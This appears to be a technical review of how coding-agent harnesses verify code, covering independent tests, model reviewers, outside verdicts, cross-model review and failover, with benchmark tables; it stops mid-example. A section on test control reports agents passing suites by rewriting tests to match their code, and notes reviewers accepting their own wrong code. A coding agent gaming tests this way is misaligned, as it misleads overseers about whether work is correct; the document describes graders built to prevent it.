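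Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code, in the same conversation, detected about 14% of the mistakes. Tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step or check its tests did not close the gap. Low coverage does not explain the gap, because the tests from all approaches executed nearly every line of the code. More likely, a model that has seen the code treats the code's output as the expected result. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found the same behavior in agents that wrote tests for 240 real projects.

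A harness should therefore start the tester without the coder's history or code, as AgentCoder did in 2023. This takes little extra effort, but it leaves three quarters of these difficult mistakes undetected.

Independent tests also reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the descriptions of BOBA-Bench requests, then ran the suites on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 30% to 56% of the suites. The models had to guess details that the descriptions left open, and some suites did not run.

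Whether a gate built from such tests helps depends on the quality of the tests. The clearest experiment on real repositories is *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026). A test agent reads the bug report and the unrepaired code and writes a test. The harness accepts the test only if it fails on the unrepaired code, then freezes it. A separate repair agent, which cannot change the test, can revise its fix up to five times if the test fails.

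The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with Qwen3.5-35B as the repair agent throughout. A test counts as valid if it fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference fix.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen after training in test writing | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
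| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% |

Bad tests were worse than no test, presumably because the agent changed correct fixes to satisfy them. The agent could make extra revisions in every row except the first, so extra computation may explain part of the gains, but it cannot explain why the same extra revisions lowered the score when the tests were bad.

A good test can catch a case the coder overlooked. In one Django bug, a function was supposed to reject any argument of the wrong type. The first fix checked the type only when the argument was non-empty, so an empty list was accepted. The independent test used an empty list, and the agent corrected the condition.

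With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the gate raised success on SWE-bench Verified from 81.5% to 85.7%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, it added only 0.7 points, while feedback from the hidden tests added 11.8. Tao and colleagues suggest that a single generated test covers too little of a Pro task. Pro tasks average about 14 hidden tests of new behaviour, compared with 3 in Verified.

Agent-written tests have other weaknesses that affect a gate's error rates:

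- *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents are more likely to use mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. A test against a stand-in for the payment service can pass while the real connection is broken.
- *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents' tests more often depend on uncontrolled randomness or mishandled files. Such tests can fail on correct code.

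Mutation testing is a more useful measure than the number of tests, which doesn't reveal either problem. For this, a program deliberately breaks correct code and records whether the tests fail. *SWE Atlas* (2026) graded tests partly this way and found that better models wrote fewer tests but caught more of the right failures.

### Asking another model

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) describes the trade-off between running code and having a model judge it. Running the code gives a verdict based on the actual project but requires a working environment for each task. A model judge that doesn't run the code is easier to set up, but it may respond to the code's style instead of its behaviour.

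In BOBA-Bench, ten models each reviewed 1,090 wrong implementations, every one paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same author. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, and they could write and run tests.

Seven of the models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Even the best reviewer, Opus 5.5, rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one in only 19% of pairs. The table applies the gate formula to some of these results, assuming that 80% of submissions are correct. The first row treats a FeatureArc agent's final test run as a gate that rejects any submission without a passing result.

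| Gate | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Accepted code that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own final test run | 70% | 23% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as reviewer | 77% | 8% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as reviewer | 95% | 2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 as reviewer | 55% | 42% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra as reviewer | 40% | 58% | 80% |

None of these gates improves much on the 80% that the harness would get by accepting everything. For an agent that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer as strict as GPT-6 Astra would be even less useful, because about 19 of every 20 rejections would be false alarms.

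The test was hard on the reviewers in two ways. They saw only mistakes that had survived the author's own checks, so they would probably catch more in unfinished work. Some of the code counted as wrong may also have been defensible. Model judges examined 4,787 failed requests and attributed 795 (17%) to hidden tests that were stricter than the description or conflicted with it. But even if 17% of the wrong implementations were defensible and Opus 5.5 accepted all of them, it would still have accepted about 72% of the rest.

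The three GPT reviewers also accepted wrong code more often when they had written it themselves (68% to 82%) than when another author had (37% to 52%). If a harness does use a model to decide which code to accept, using a different model from the one that wrote the code is safer.

### What an outside verdict adds

Cuadron and Gupta then gave the agents an outside verdict. Whenever a request left any of the chain's hidden tests failing, the agent got one message saying that verification had failed, without details, and one chance to repair the code. The last request got no such chance. The table compares single attempts at all 280 chains:

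| Model | Chains completed, no message | With message | Chains with a regression, no message | With message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.8% | 73.9% | 21.1% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.7% | 69.6% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.8% | 63.9% | 42.1% | 46.1% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 67.1% | 31.1% | 34.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51.1% | 53.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.9% | 52.9% | 37.1% | 45.7% |
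| GLM-5.3 | 46.4% | 68.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.7% | 46.8% | 43.2% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.4% | 52.5% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 44.6% | 41.1% | 50.0% |

Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, and the gain was significant for seven of the ten models. The repairs took 47 to 294 extra model calls per chain and sometimes broke other things, so more chains had a regression at some point. In a related experiment, restarting the agent in a fresh conversation without the message did not help, so the gain seems to have come from the verdict itself.

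These gains are close to a best case, because the verdict came from the same hidden tests that graded the final code. A person who tries out the feature will miss some failures. The researchers estimate that one run of the tests costs about a tenth of a cent, but this excludes the main expense, which is writing them.

Telling the agent which tests failed worked much better than repeating the rejection. Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its mistakes in one round when it was told which tests failed. With a bare rejection message, it repaired 16.8% in one round and 28.8% after four. The corresponding figures for GPT-6.1 Sol were 37.1%, 12.6% and 14.4%. The agents also made bolder changes when they knew which tests failed. In about 12% of rounds, these changes broke something that had worked, compared with 5% to 7% with the bare message.

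To find out what false alarms cost, Cuadron and Gupta rejected some correct submissions at random, while still catching every wrong one. In one version the agent received the message in the conversation in which it had written the code. In the other it had to start a new conversation. The table shows how many of 100 chains each model completed:

| Model and conversation | No verdicts | Perfect verdicts | 10% of correct work rejected | 50% of correct work rejected |
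|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, same conversation | 44 | 60 | 58 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Astra, same conversation | 49 | 64 | 64 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra, new conversation | 52 | 53 | 55 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, new conversation | 69 | 76 | 71 | 67 |

(The two versions count completion differently, so only figures within a row are comparable.)

Occasional false alarms did little harm in the same conversation, but rejecting half of the correct work cancelled most of the benefit. The strict GPT reviewers rejected about half of the correct code and also missed 40% to 55% of the wrong code, so using them as gates would probably give worse results than those in the last column.

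When a check wrongly reported an error, the agent broke correct code less than 2% of the time if it was still in the conversation where it wrote the code, and between 3.5% and 11.4% of the time in a new one. In a new conversation, the agent has to work out again what the code does before changing it. A harness should therefore report a failed check to the agent that wrote the code while that agent still has its conversation history.

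### Who should control the tests?

Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task. Gibbs (2026) points out in *Loop Engineering* that a test suite may pass only because an agent rewrote the tests to match its code. An agent should therefore not be able to change the tests for its own code, and neither should a reviewer who is allowed to rewrite that code.

BOBA-Bench's grader enforces this by running outside the agent's container and restoring the test files from clean copies before every run. It counts only tests that pass, so deleting, renaming or skipping a test has the same effect as failing it. When a requirement does change, the person who asked for the change should approve the new expected results.

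Even protected tests can be too permissive, as *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) also notes. *VReAct* (2026), a proposed harness design, works through the example of a bug in which timestamps lose their time zone. The harness first checks that each edit applies and passes its own tests, then runs the rest of the suite, and finally reruns the test that came with the bug report. According to the proposal, no gate can show whether the patch fixes the bug or only satisfies that last test.

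Withholding some tests from the agent gives partial protection. A fix tailored to a visible example, such as splitting 10.00 euros three ways, would also have to work for an amount and a number of customers that the agent has not seen.

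## Does review by another agent make code more correct?

Review by a second agent makes code more correct when the writer often fails and the reviewer is at least as capable as the writer. Review adds little when the writer is strong, and a reviewer weaker than the writer can make the code worse. Using the same budget for more attempts has so far worked about as well as adding a reviewer.

### What the reviewer does with the code

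In the billing example, suppose the coder's loop handles charges but skips refunds because they are negative amounts. A reviewer that only comments might point this out and leave the fix to the coder. A reviewer that accepts or rejects the code acts as a verification gate. A reviewer that rewrites returns a whole program, which replaces the coder's draft.

A gate can't damage the code itself. It usually fails by letting wrong code through, as the reviewers in BOBA-Bench and the verifiers in TeamBench often did. A reviewer that rewrites code can also turn a correct program into a wrong one. A reviewer that comments can cause the same damage if the coder follows bad advice, but the coder can ignore it.

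### When fixes outnumber breakages

Let p be the share of drafts that are correct, f the chance that the reviewer fixes a wrong draft, and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. Review then changes the pass rate by:

change = (1 − p) × f − p × b

A reviewer might fix half of the wrong drafts and break 5% of the correct ones. If the coder gets 80 of 100 tasks right, the reviewer would fix 10 and break 4, raising the total to 86. With a coder that gets 95 right, the same reviewer would fix 2.5 and break 4.75 on average, lowering the total to 92.75.

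Review breaks even when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

p = f / (f + b)

For this reviewer, the break-even point is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. It helps writers with a lower pass rate and harms writers with a higher one. As the writer improves, there are fewer drafts to fix and more to break, so the reviewer has to be more and more careful:

| Writer's pass rate | Highest break rate at which a reviewer that fixes half of the wrong drafts does no harm |
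|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |

The reviewer's fix rate will probably fall too, because the mistakes a strong writer still makes tend to be hard ones. The formula also applies to a reviewer that comments, if f and b describe the whole process of commenting and revising.

### Two models reviewing each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote Python solutions to 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the solution but could not run any code. It had to return a complete program, either the original or a revised version, which the researchers graded with hidden tests.

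| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Final pass rate | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% | $0.39 | 136 s |
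| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% | $0.38 | 118 s |

Both reviewers significantly improved GPT-5.5's drafts. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse, though the effect was only just significant (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). At the rates in the last row, GPT-5.5's review would help only a writer with a pass rate below 71%. To avoid lowering Claude's pass rate, it could have broken at most 3 of Claude's 106 correct drafts.

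Each reviewer fixed 30% of Claude's wrong drafts, compared with 64% and 79% of GPT-5.5's. One would expect this if a strong writer's remaining mistakes are harder to fix. But Claude wrote only ten wrong drafts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

GPT-5.5 also broke a larger share of Claude's correct drafts (12%) than of its own (7%). This may be chance, but a plausible reason is that some of Claude's correct drafts solve problems that GPT-5.5 can't solve itself, which makes them risky for it to rewrite. In one case, Claude had written a working program that found medians with a sorted list. GPT-5.5 rewrote it with a different data structure, and the new version failed the hidden tests.

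No reviewed pair beat Claude working alone. GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer solved 104 tasks at 44 cents each, while Claude alone solved 106 at 23 cents each. Claude's review cost about 25 cents per task, slightly more than having Claude write a solution from scratch. Claude could therefore have ignored GPT-5.5's drafts and solved about as many tasks itself, so this result doesn't show that the drafts helped.

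GPT-5.5's review of its own drafts is better evidence that reviewing can help. If it had simply started again each time, its expected pass rate would have been about 72%, not 84.5%. There are two reasons for caution, though:

- Some fixes may have had little to do with the code. In one case, Claude rescued a GPT-5.5 draft by removing formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading it. Running the program once would have revealed this. Xiang and colleagues did not classify all the fixes, so the number of such cases is unknown.
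- GPT-5.5 spent less than half as long on a draft as Claude did, and even with self-review it took less time than Claude alone. A longer first attempt might have caught the same mistakes. The researchers used only one reasoning setting, so they could not test this.

The experiment covers one pair of models on short contest problems. The difference between the two mixed pairs (104 tasks against 96) was not statistically significant. The prompt also required the reviewer to return a program every time, which may have encouraged needless rewriting. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs changing, and to keep the writer's structure when in doubt.

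They also say that neither model could have seen the solutions in training. This is doubtful, because both models came out in 2026 and the newest problems in LiveCodeBench's latest release date from April 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026). Claude's lead would be inflated if it had memorised more of the solutions than GPT-5.5.

### What earlier work on self-repair found

The idea that a reviewer's relative strength matters predates these models. In the 2024 paper *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson and colleagues had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 try to repair programs that had failed tests. According to Xiang and colleagues' summary, models gained only modestly from repairing their own code because they were poor at working out what was wrong with it. Gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's drafts, and human feedback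 worked much better than the models' own.

Olausson and colleagues also compared self-repair with writing the same number of fresh programs, which is a harder test than comparing it with a single draft. Kadam reports that the advantage of self-repair was often modest and sometimes absent. Xiang and colleagues did not include this test.

A coder and a reviewer together can occasionally beat the stronger of the two models working alone. Miller's small coder, reviewed by Qwen3-32B, solved six more of the 164 HumanEval+ problems than Qwen3-32B did alone, though the coder's list of allowed imports may have helped.

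### Is a reviewer better than more attempts?

Kadam compared review with repeated attempts, allowing each set-up four calls per task. In the first, a reviewer with its own context and a list of criteria gives feedback on the coder's draft, and the coder revises it. In the second, the coder makes several independent attempts. The harness discards those that fail the visible tests and keeps the one with the fewest warnings from code-analysis tools. The calls could differ in length, so the two set-ups did not necessarily use the same number of tokens.

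The most relevant results come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in real repositories. Its creators wrote the tasks from scratch in 2026, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions. Here each of the four calls was a complete agent run. The table shows the share of tasks solved by six of the thirteen models and the average for all of them:

| Model | One run | Coder and reviewer | Best of four runs |
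|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.6% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76.4% | 78.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.2% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 71.6% | 75.5% | 74.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.5% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 59.2% | 56.3% | 58.4% |
| Average of all 13 models | 55.6% | 56.3% | 56.4% |

On average, a reviewer added 0.7 points to a single run, and four independent runs added 0.8. The reviewer helped seven models and harmed six. Its largest effect was a gain of 3.8 points, which is smaller than the margins of error of 4 to 7 points that Kadam gives for four of the models. The strongest models may benefit slightly, but these results can't confirm it.

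On short problems, the effect of the reviewer depended on how often the coder was already right. The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B shows this well:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Coder and reviewer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 96.1% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, February to April 2025 | 69.9% | 85.0% | 74.4% |
| Programming contests after July 1, 2026 | 27.7% | 28.8% | 29.1% |

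The loss in the first row and the gain in the second are both larger than the margin of error. Both fit the break-even formula, since there is almost nothing to fix at 96% and plenty at 70%. The newest contests left even more to fix, but most of those problems were probably too hard for the reviewer too. The loss on HumanEval+ may have another cause, because best of four, which involved no reviewer, also lowered the score there. Kadam suggests that the model may have memorised some solutions, or that its first score was partly luck.

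The second row is also the only one of 15 correctness comparisons in which the reviewer did significantly better than best of four. The reviewer did significantly worse in two, and the difference was not significant in the other 12.

Developers also use review to make code easier to maintain, and here too the comparison with a single attempt is misleading. Kadam's reviewer reduced maintainability warnings for every model in the main experiment, but best of four reduced them further. This measure favours best of four, which uses similar warnings to choose its winner. On measures not used in that choice, such as code complexity and resistance to attacks, best of four still matched or beat the reviewer in 13 of 16 comparisons.

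### Several specialised reviewers

If one reviewer misses too much, a harness can use several, each looking for a particular kind of problem. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, tested this on 328 Java changes with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. One of their systems, Hydra Reviewer, has 18 agents for 18 aspects of quality, such as naming, performance and security. Each agent writes a comment, checks that it is on topic and removes irrelevant parts. Another model call then merges the comments. For comparison, the researchers put all 18 sets of instructions into a single prompt.

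The single prompt used 1,610 tokens per review and Hydra Reviewer used 47,222, about 29 times as many. Model judges rated 55.8% of the single prompt's reviews as fully accurate, compared with 48.6% of Hydra Reviewer's. In a second pair of systems, whose agents could use tools, the specialised team scored 74.9% on accuracy and the single agent scored 63.6%. But the team asked for a specific improvement to the code in only 79.6% of its reviews, compared with 97.8% for the single agent, and used almost ten times as many tokens.

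Li and colleagues then had another model revise the code according to the comments. Revisions based on Hydra Reviewer's comments had significantly more problems than those based on the single prompt's in 15 of the 18 aspects. In the aspect closest to correctness, whether the code does what it should, revisions averaged 1.64 problems per change with Hydra Reviewer's comments and 0.94 with the single prompt's. When both systems revised code according to comments written by people, this difference disappeared (0.76 and 0.82).

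These counts come from model judges, whose agreement with two human experts was only moderate for some aspects. The researchers did not run tests on the revised code or include a condition without review. The experiment is decent evidence that 18 reviewers are not worth 29 times the tokens, at least with this model, but it cannot show whether any review made the code more correct.

Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, argues that specialised reviewers should find more bugs together than any one of them alone, because they look for different things. The four "agents" in the experiment are sets of fixed rules, not language models. They check for logic errors, security holes, slow code and poor style, and the system combines their scores into one verdict. Rajan tested every combination on 29 short programs. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

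| Checkers | Faulty programs caught (of 24) | Correct programs rejected (of 5) | Right verdicts (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 19 | 2 | 22 |
| Correctness and performance | 20 | 2 | 23 |
| Correctness and security | 17 | 2 | 20 |
| All four | 18 | 2 | 21 |
| Performance only, or style only | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best pair of checkers beat all four together by two programs, and adding the style checker to that pair didn't change the result. Adding the security checker to the correctness checker made the system miss two more faulty programs. A likely reason is that the verdict depends partly on a weighted average in which security counts most, so a clean security result can outweigh a warning about correctness. A harness that combines several reviewers should let a serious finding from any one of them decide the verdict.

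Rajan reports that using four checking agents instead of one raises accuracy by 39.7 points. This figure compares all four with the average single checker, including two that never flagged anything. The full system did slightly worse than the correctness checker alone. Because 24 of the 29 programs in the sample were faulty, a system that rejected everything would have been right more often than any combination of checkers.

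### Do models from different providers make different mistakes?

Developers who use a reviewer from another provider often do so because they expect it to notice what the writer overlooked. This works only if the two models don't make the same errors too often. Decades ago, engineers asked whether human programmers make the same errors, because they hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the output by vote. In a well-known 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that independently written versions often failed on the same inputs.

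*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated that experiment with AI. Five coding tools running 23 models wrote versions of the original program in three programming languages. The program uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers ran the 48 versions that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

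Using a different tool, which mostly meant a model from a different company, made identical failures only a little less common. When both versions in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%), compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%).

Most of the shared failures came from one misunderstanding. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method finds the smallest circle that contains the points, but many versions used the circle that passes through all three, which is far too large when the points lie almost in a line. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding would approve this code. Still, taking a vote among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, because some versions got it right.

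Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered more ground, with 224 contest problems and twelve mostly older or smaller models. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance:

expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests the two programs fail, and T is the total number of tests. If two programs each fail 3 of 10 tests, they should share 0.9 failures on average. Sharing all 3 would be 3 standard deviations above that average.

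Across all pairs, the overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance. Pairs from different models scored 0.36 lower than pairs from the same model, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. On unusual inputs, such as the largest allowed values, the average rose to 3.39. Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others and the formula treats them all as equally hard. But the overlap still matters, because a reviewer is likely to struggle with the hard cases too.

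Nogueira and colleagues also tested voting among groups of five programs. Groups with programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. The choice of models also matters, because some pairs overlap less than others. The lowest overlap was 0.80, between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

It is unclear whether models' errors become more or less alike as models improve. In that study, stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models. But an analysis of over 350 models on mostly multiple-choice questions found that larger and more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors (cited in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*).

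All these experiments compare mistakes made in writing code. Song instead measured which errors reviewers find, by planting five errors in each of 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten of the documents were code modules, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. When the same model reviewed a document twice in fresh conversations, both reviews found 52% of the errors that either one found. When two different models reviewed it, the overlap was 37% to 46%.

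One review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining models. A small outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The Claude results are less reliable than the others because Song had no original model output to check them against.

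The results from Xiang and colleagues also suggest that a reviewer's ability matters more than its provider. Without help from Claude, GPT-5.5 achieved 13 of the 18 points of improvement on its own drafts. On Claude's drafts, the reviewer from the other provider did significantly worse than Claude itself, with ten fewer tasks solved.

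## What does falling back to another model or provider do?

Failover lets an agent finish tasks that an outage would have stopped, but it doesn't improve the code. If the fallback model is weaker, the finished work is slightly less correct on average. Escalating to a stronger model can raise a weak model's success rate if a check reliably catches the weak model's failures, but even then it seldom does much better than using the stronger model from the start.

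In both cases one model takes over from another, whereas a reviewer from a second provider works alongside the writer. The two mechanisms differ at every step:

| | Failover | Escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Timeout, rate limit or server error | Failed test, rejected review or too much time spent |
| Next model | Any available one, often of similar strength or weaker | Usually a stronger one |
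| What it receives | The same request, with the history so far, and the edited files | Anything from the full history to only the original task |
| Who verifies the result | Nobody, unless the harness has a gate anyway | The check that triggered the switch |

In the billing example, a rate-limit error gives no information about whether the code is right, so failover only lets the work continue. Escalation starts only when a check fails, so it never happens if no test includes a refund.

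### What failover does to correctness

Suppose the main model is available for 99% of tasks and solves 80% of those it attempts, while the fallback is always available and solves 65%.

| | Tasks with a result | Correct results, as a share of all tasks | Correct results, as a share of delivered results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failover | 99% | 79.20% | 80.00% |
| Failover | 100% | 79.85% | 79.85% |

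The fallback handles one task in 100 and solves 65% of the tasks it handles, which raises the share of all tasks solved by 0.65 percentage points. It also gives wrong results on 0.35% of all tasks, which would otherwise have had no result. If a wrong result does more harm than a missing one, it might be better for the harness to wait for the main model to return.

A coding run makes many model calls, so even a low failure rate per call can end many runs early. If 1% of calls failed independently and any failure ended the run, 61% of 50-call runs would finish (0.99⁵⁰). Retrying the same provider handles most brief failures, so falling back is mainly useful for outages that outlast the retries.

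No one appears to have measured how failover affects the correctness of real code. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites AgentChaos, a benchmark that injects faults into the connection to the model. These faults reportedly lowered pass@1 by up to 50 points, but the result doesn't show how much of that loss failover would recover. An experiment could measure this by giving the same agent the same tasks and the same simulated outages, with and without failover. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can already inject the rate limits and timeouts needed.

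### Does the next model get the history?

A harness normally sends the whole history with every call, so another provider can continue from the same request. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tested what happens when a gateway, a program that passes requests to different providers, drops that history.

Researchers wrote 150 conversations of 7 to 11 turns to test what happens when one model takes over from another. The first message stated a fact, such as a codename, and the last message asked for it. GPT-4o-mini handled each conversation until a simulated failure at the last message, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over. Over five repetitions, Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases when it received the full history, and in none when it received only the last message.

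The zero was inevitable because Claude could not recall a codename it had never received. Pandey and Singh, whose company has its own failover proxy, say that dropping the history is the industry standard. But they also say that the gateway LiteLLM forwards the identical request and that its competitor Portkey retries with the same payload. If a coding harness puts the full history in each request, gateways that work this way should preserve it. The risk of losing the history is greater if the harness leaves it with the provider and sends only the newest message.

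Even a complete history may not work with another provider, because providers format tool calls differently. Woo and colleagues ran 24 multi-turn tasks on several programs for serving models. One program could not parse Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls, and two others rejected histories with several tool calls in one message. Between 120 and 137 runs on each program ended in errors, all of them with Llama 3.1 8B. So switching to another host of the same model can break a run that the outage would only have delayed.

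Two experiments on SWE-bench Verified show how much the history is worth to a model that takes over a coding task. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in 75 tasks and had models of similar size continue. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched between a weaker and a stronger model from the same company at seven fixed points, all in the first half of a typical run. The edited files remained in place every time. The table shows the share of tasks solved when the next model received only the files and the task, and when it also received the full history:

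| Switch | First model | Next model | Files only | Files and history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To a weaker model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.4% | 81.0% |
| To a similar model | Qwen3.6 27B | Qwen3.6 27B | 46.4% | 52.5% |
| | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | 42.5% | 49.2% |
| | Qwen3.6 27B | Devstral Small 2 24B | 34.3% | 49.2% |
| To a stronger model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.4% | 69.2% |
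| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.7% | 67.5% |

The history helped weaker and similar models, which are the usual fallbacks. In KC and Budathoki's experiment, the next model also needed 57% to 59% fewer actions and tool results with the full history. Part of the gain in solved tasks may come from the next model leaving finished work alone, since the code was already correct at 61 of the 181 points.

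Stronger models did worse when given a weak model's history, though for Claude the difference was only 3.2 points. A plausible reason is that the history contains wrong turns a stronger model would not have taken.

Runs that switched from Opus to Haiku partway through solved 65.6% of the tasks, about halfway between Haiku alone (54.6%) and Opus alone (75.8%). An outage in the middle of a task should therefore do less damage than one at the start, provided the history survives. But Ganz and colleagues planned these switches and stayed within one company's models, so they did not test a real outage or a change of provider.

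### Retry storms and silent downgrades

Failover can also overload the fallback with repeated retries, a problem called a retry storm. In an early version of their test, Pandey and Singh ran 100 conversations at once with a fallback that allowed 15 requests per minute. Every rejected request was retried after exactly two seconds. A hundred requests every two seconds is 3,000 per minute, so the limit never reset, and eventually the proxy crashed.

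The standard remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, which makes each wait longer than the last and adds a random amount so that requests don't all return together. Pandey and Singh used:

wait in seconds = min(30, 2ᵃ + a random number between 0 and 1)

Here, a is the number of earlier attempts. They say this is enough to solve the problem, but their final test also replaced the fallback with one that had a higher limit. At 15 requests per minute, 100 requests need more than six minutes, while five of these waits last at most 36 seconds in total, so most requests would still have run out of attempts. A harness with a small fallback quota also needs to queue requests or pause some of its agents.

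A silent downgrade happens when a weaker model takes over and nobody notices. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated one with 128 maths questions and two very small models. The smaller model alone matched the stored answer on 27 questions. With the larger model as a backup, the system matched 41. When the researchers made the larger model unavailable, the system returned the smaller model's answers and matched 27 again. It still answered every question, although it had tried and failed to escalate 89 of them to the larger model.

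Overall statistics can hide the drop in correctness during failover. In the availability example, failover lowers the correctness of delivered results by only 0.15 percentage points over the whole period, but during the outage correctness falls from 80% to 65%. A harness can expose the drop by recording which model produced each response and reporting each model's success rate separately.

The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that changing the model for only the last turn of a conversation changed success on a non-coding, instruction-following benchmark by between −8 and +13 points.

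### The check limits what escalation can achieve

Let p be the share of tasks that the weak model solves, a the check's false-accept rate, and s the share of the weak model's failures that the strong model can solve. If the check never rejects correct code, escalation solves:

share solved = p + (1 − p) × (1 − a) × s

False accepts do more damage than false rejects, because wrong code that passes the check never reaches the strong model. False rejects mainly add cost, since the strong model usually solves those tasks too.

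Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) studied the best case of fallback in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, using recorded runs of GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion parameters) and GLM-4.7 (355 billion) on 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In their simulated cascade, the small model tries each task first. If it runs out of time, produces no valid patch or fails the tests, the large model starts the task from scratch.

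| | Tasks solved | GPU-hours | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model only | 71.2% | 2,585 | 42 minutes |
| Cascade with a 120-minute limit | 73.4% | 2,160 | 85 minutes |

The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours but took twice as long. The extra 2.2 points come from about ten tasks that only the small model solved. Each model ran once per task, so a second attempt by the large model might have raised the score as much.

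Escalation was triggered by the benchmark's own hidden tests, which also graded the final code, so any solution that passed the check was also graded correct. Zhou and colleagues credit the time limit with separating easy tasks from hard ones, but the biggest saving came at 120 minutes, which was already the limit for every run. At that setting, the separation must have come mostly from the hidden tests.

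A developer has a weaker check. Suppose, roughly in line with this experiment, that the small model solves 45 of 100 tasks, and the large model solves 71, including 28 of the 55 that the small one fails. With false-accept rates from earlier experiments, escalation would give:

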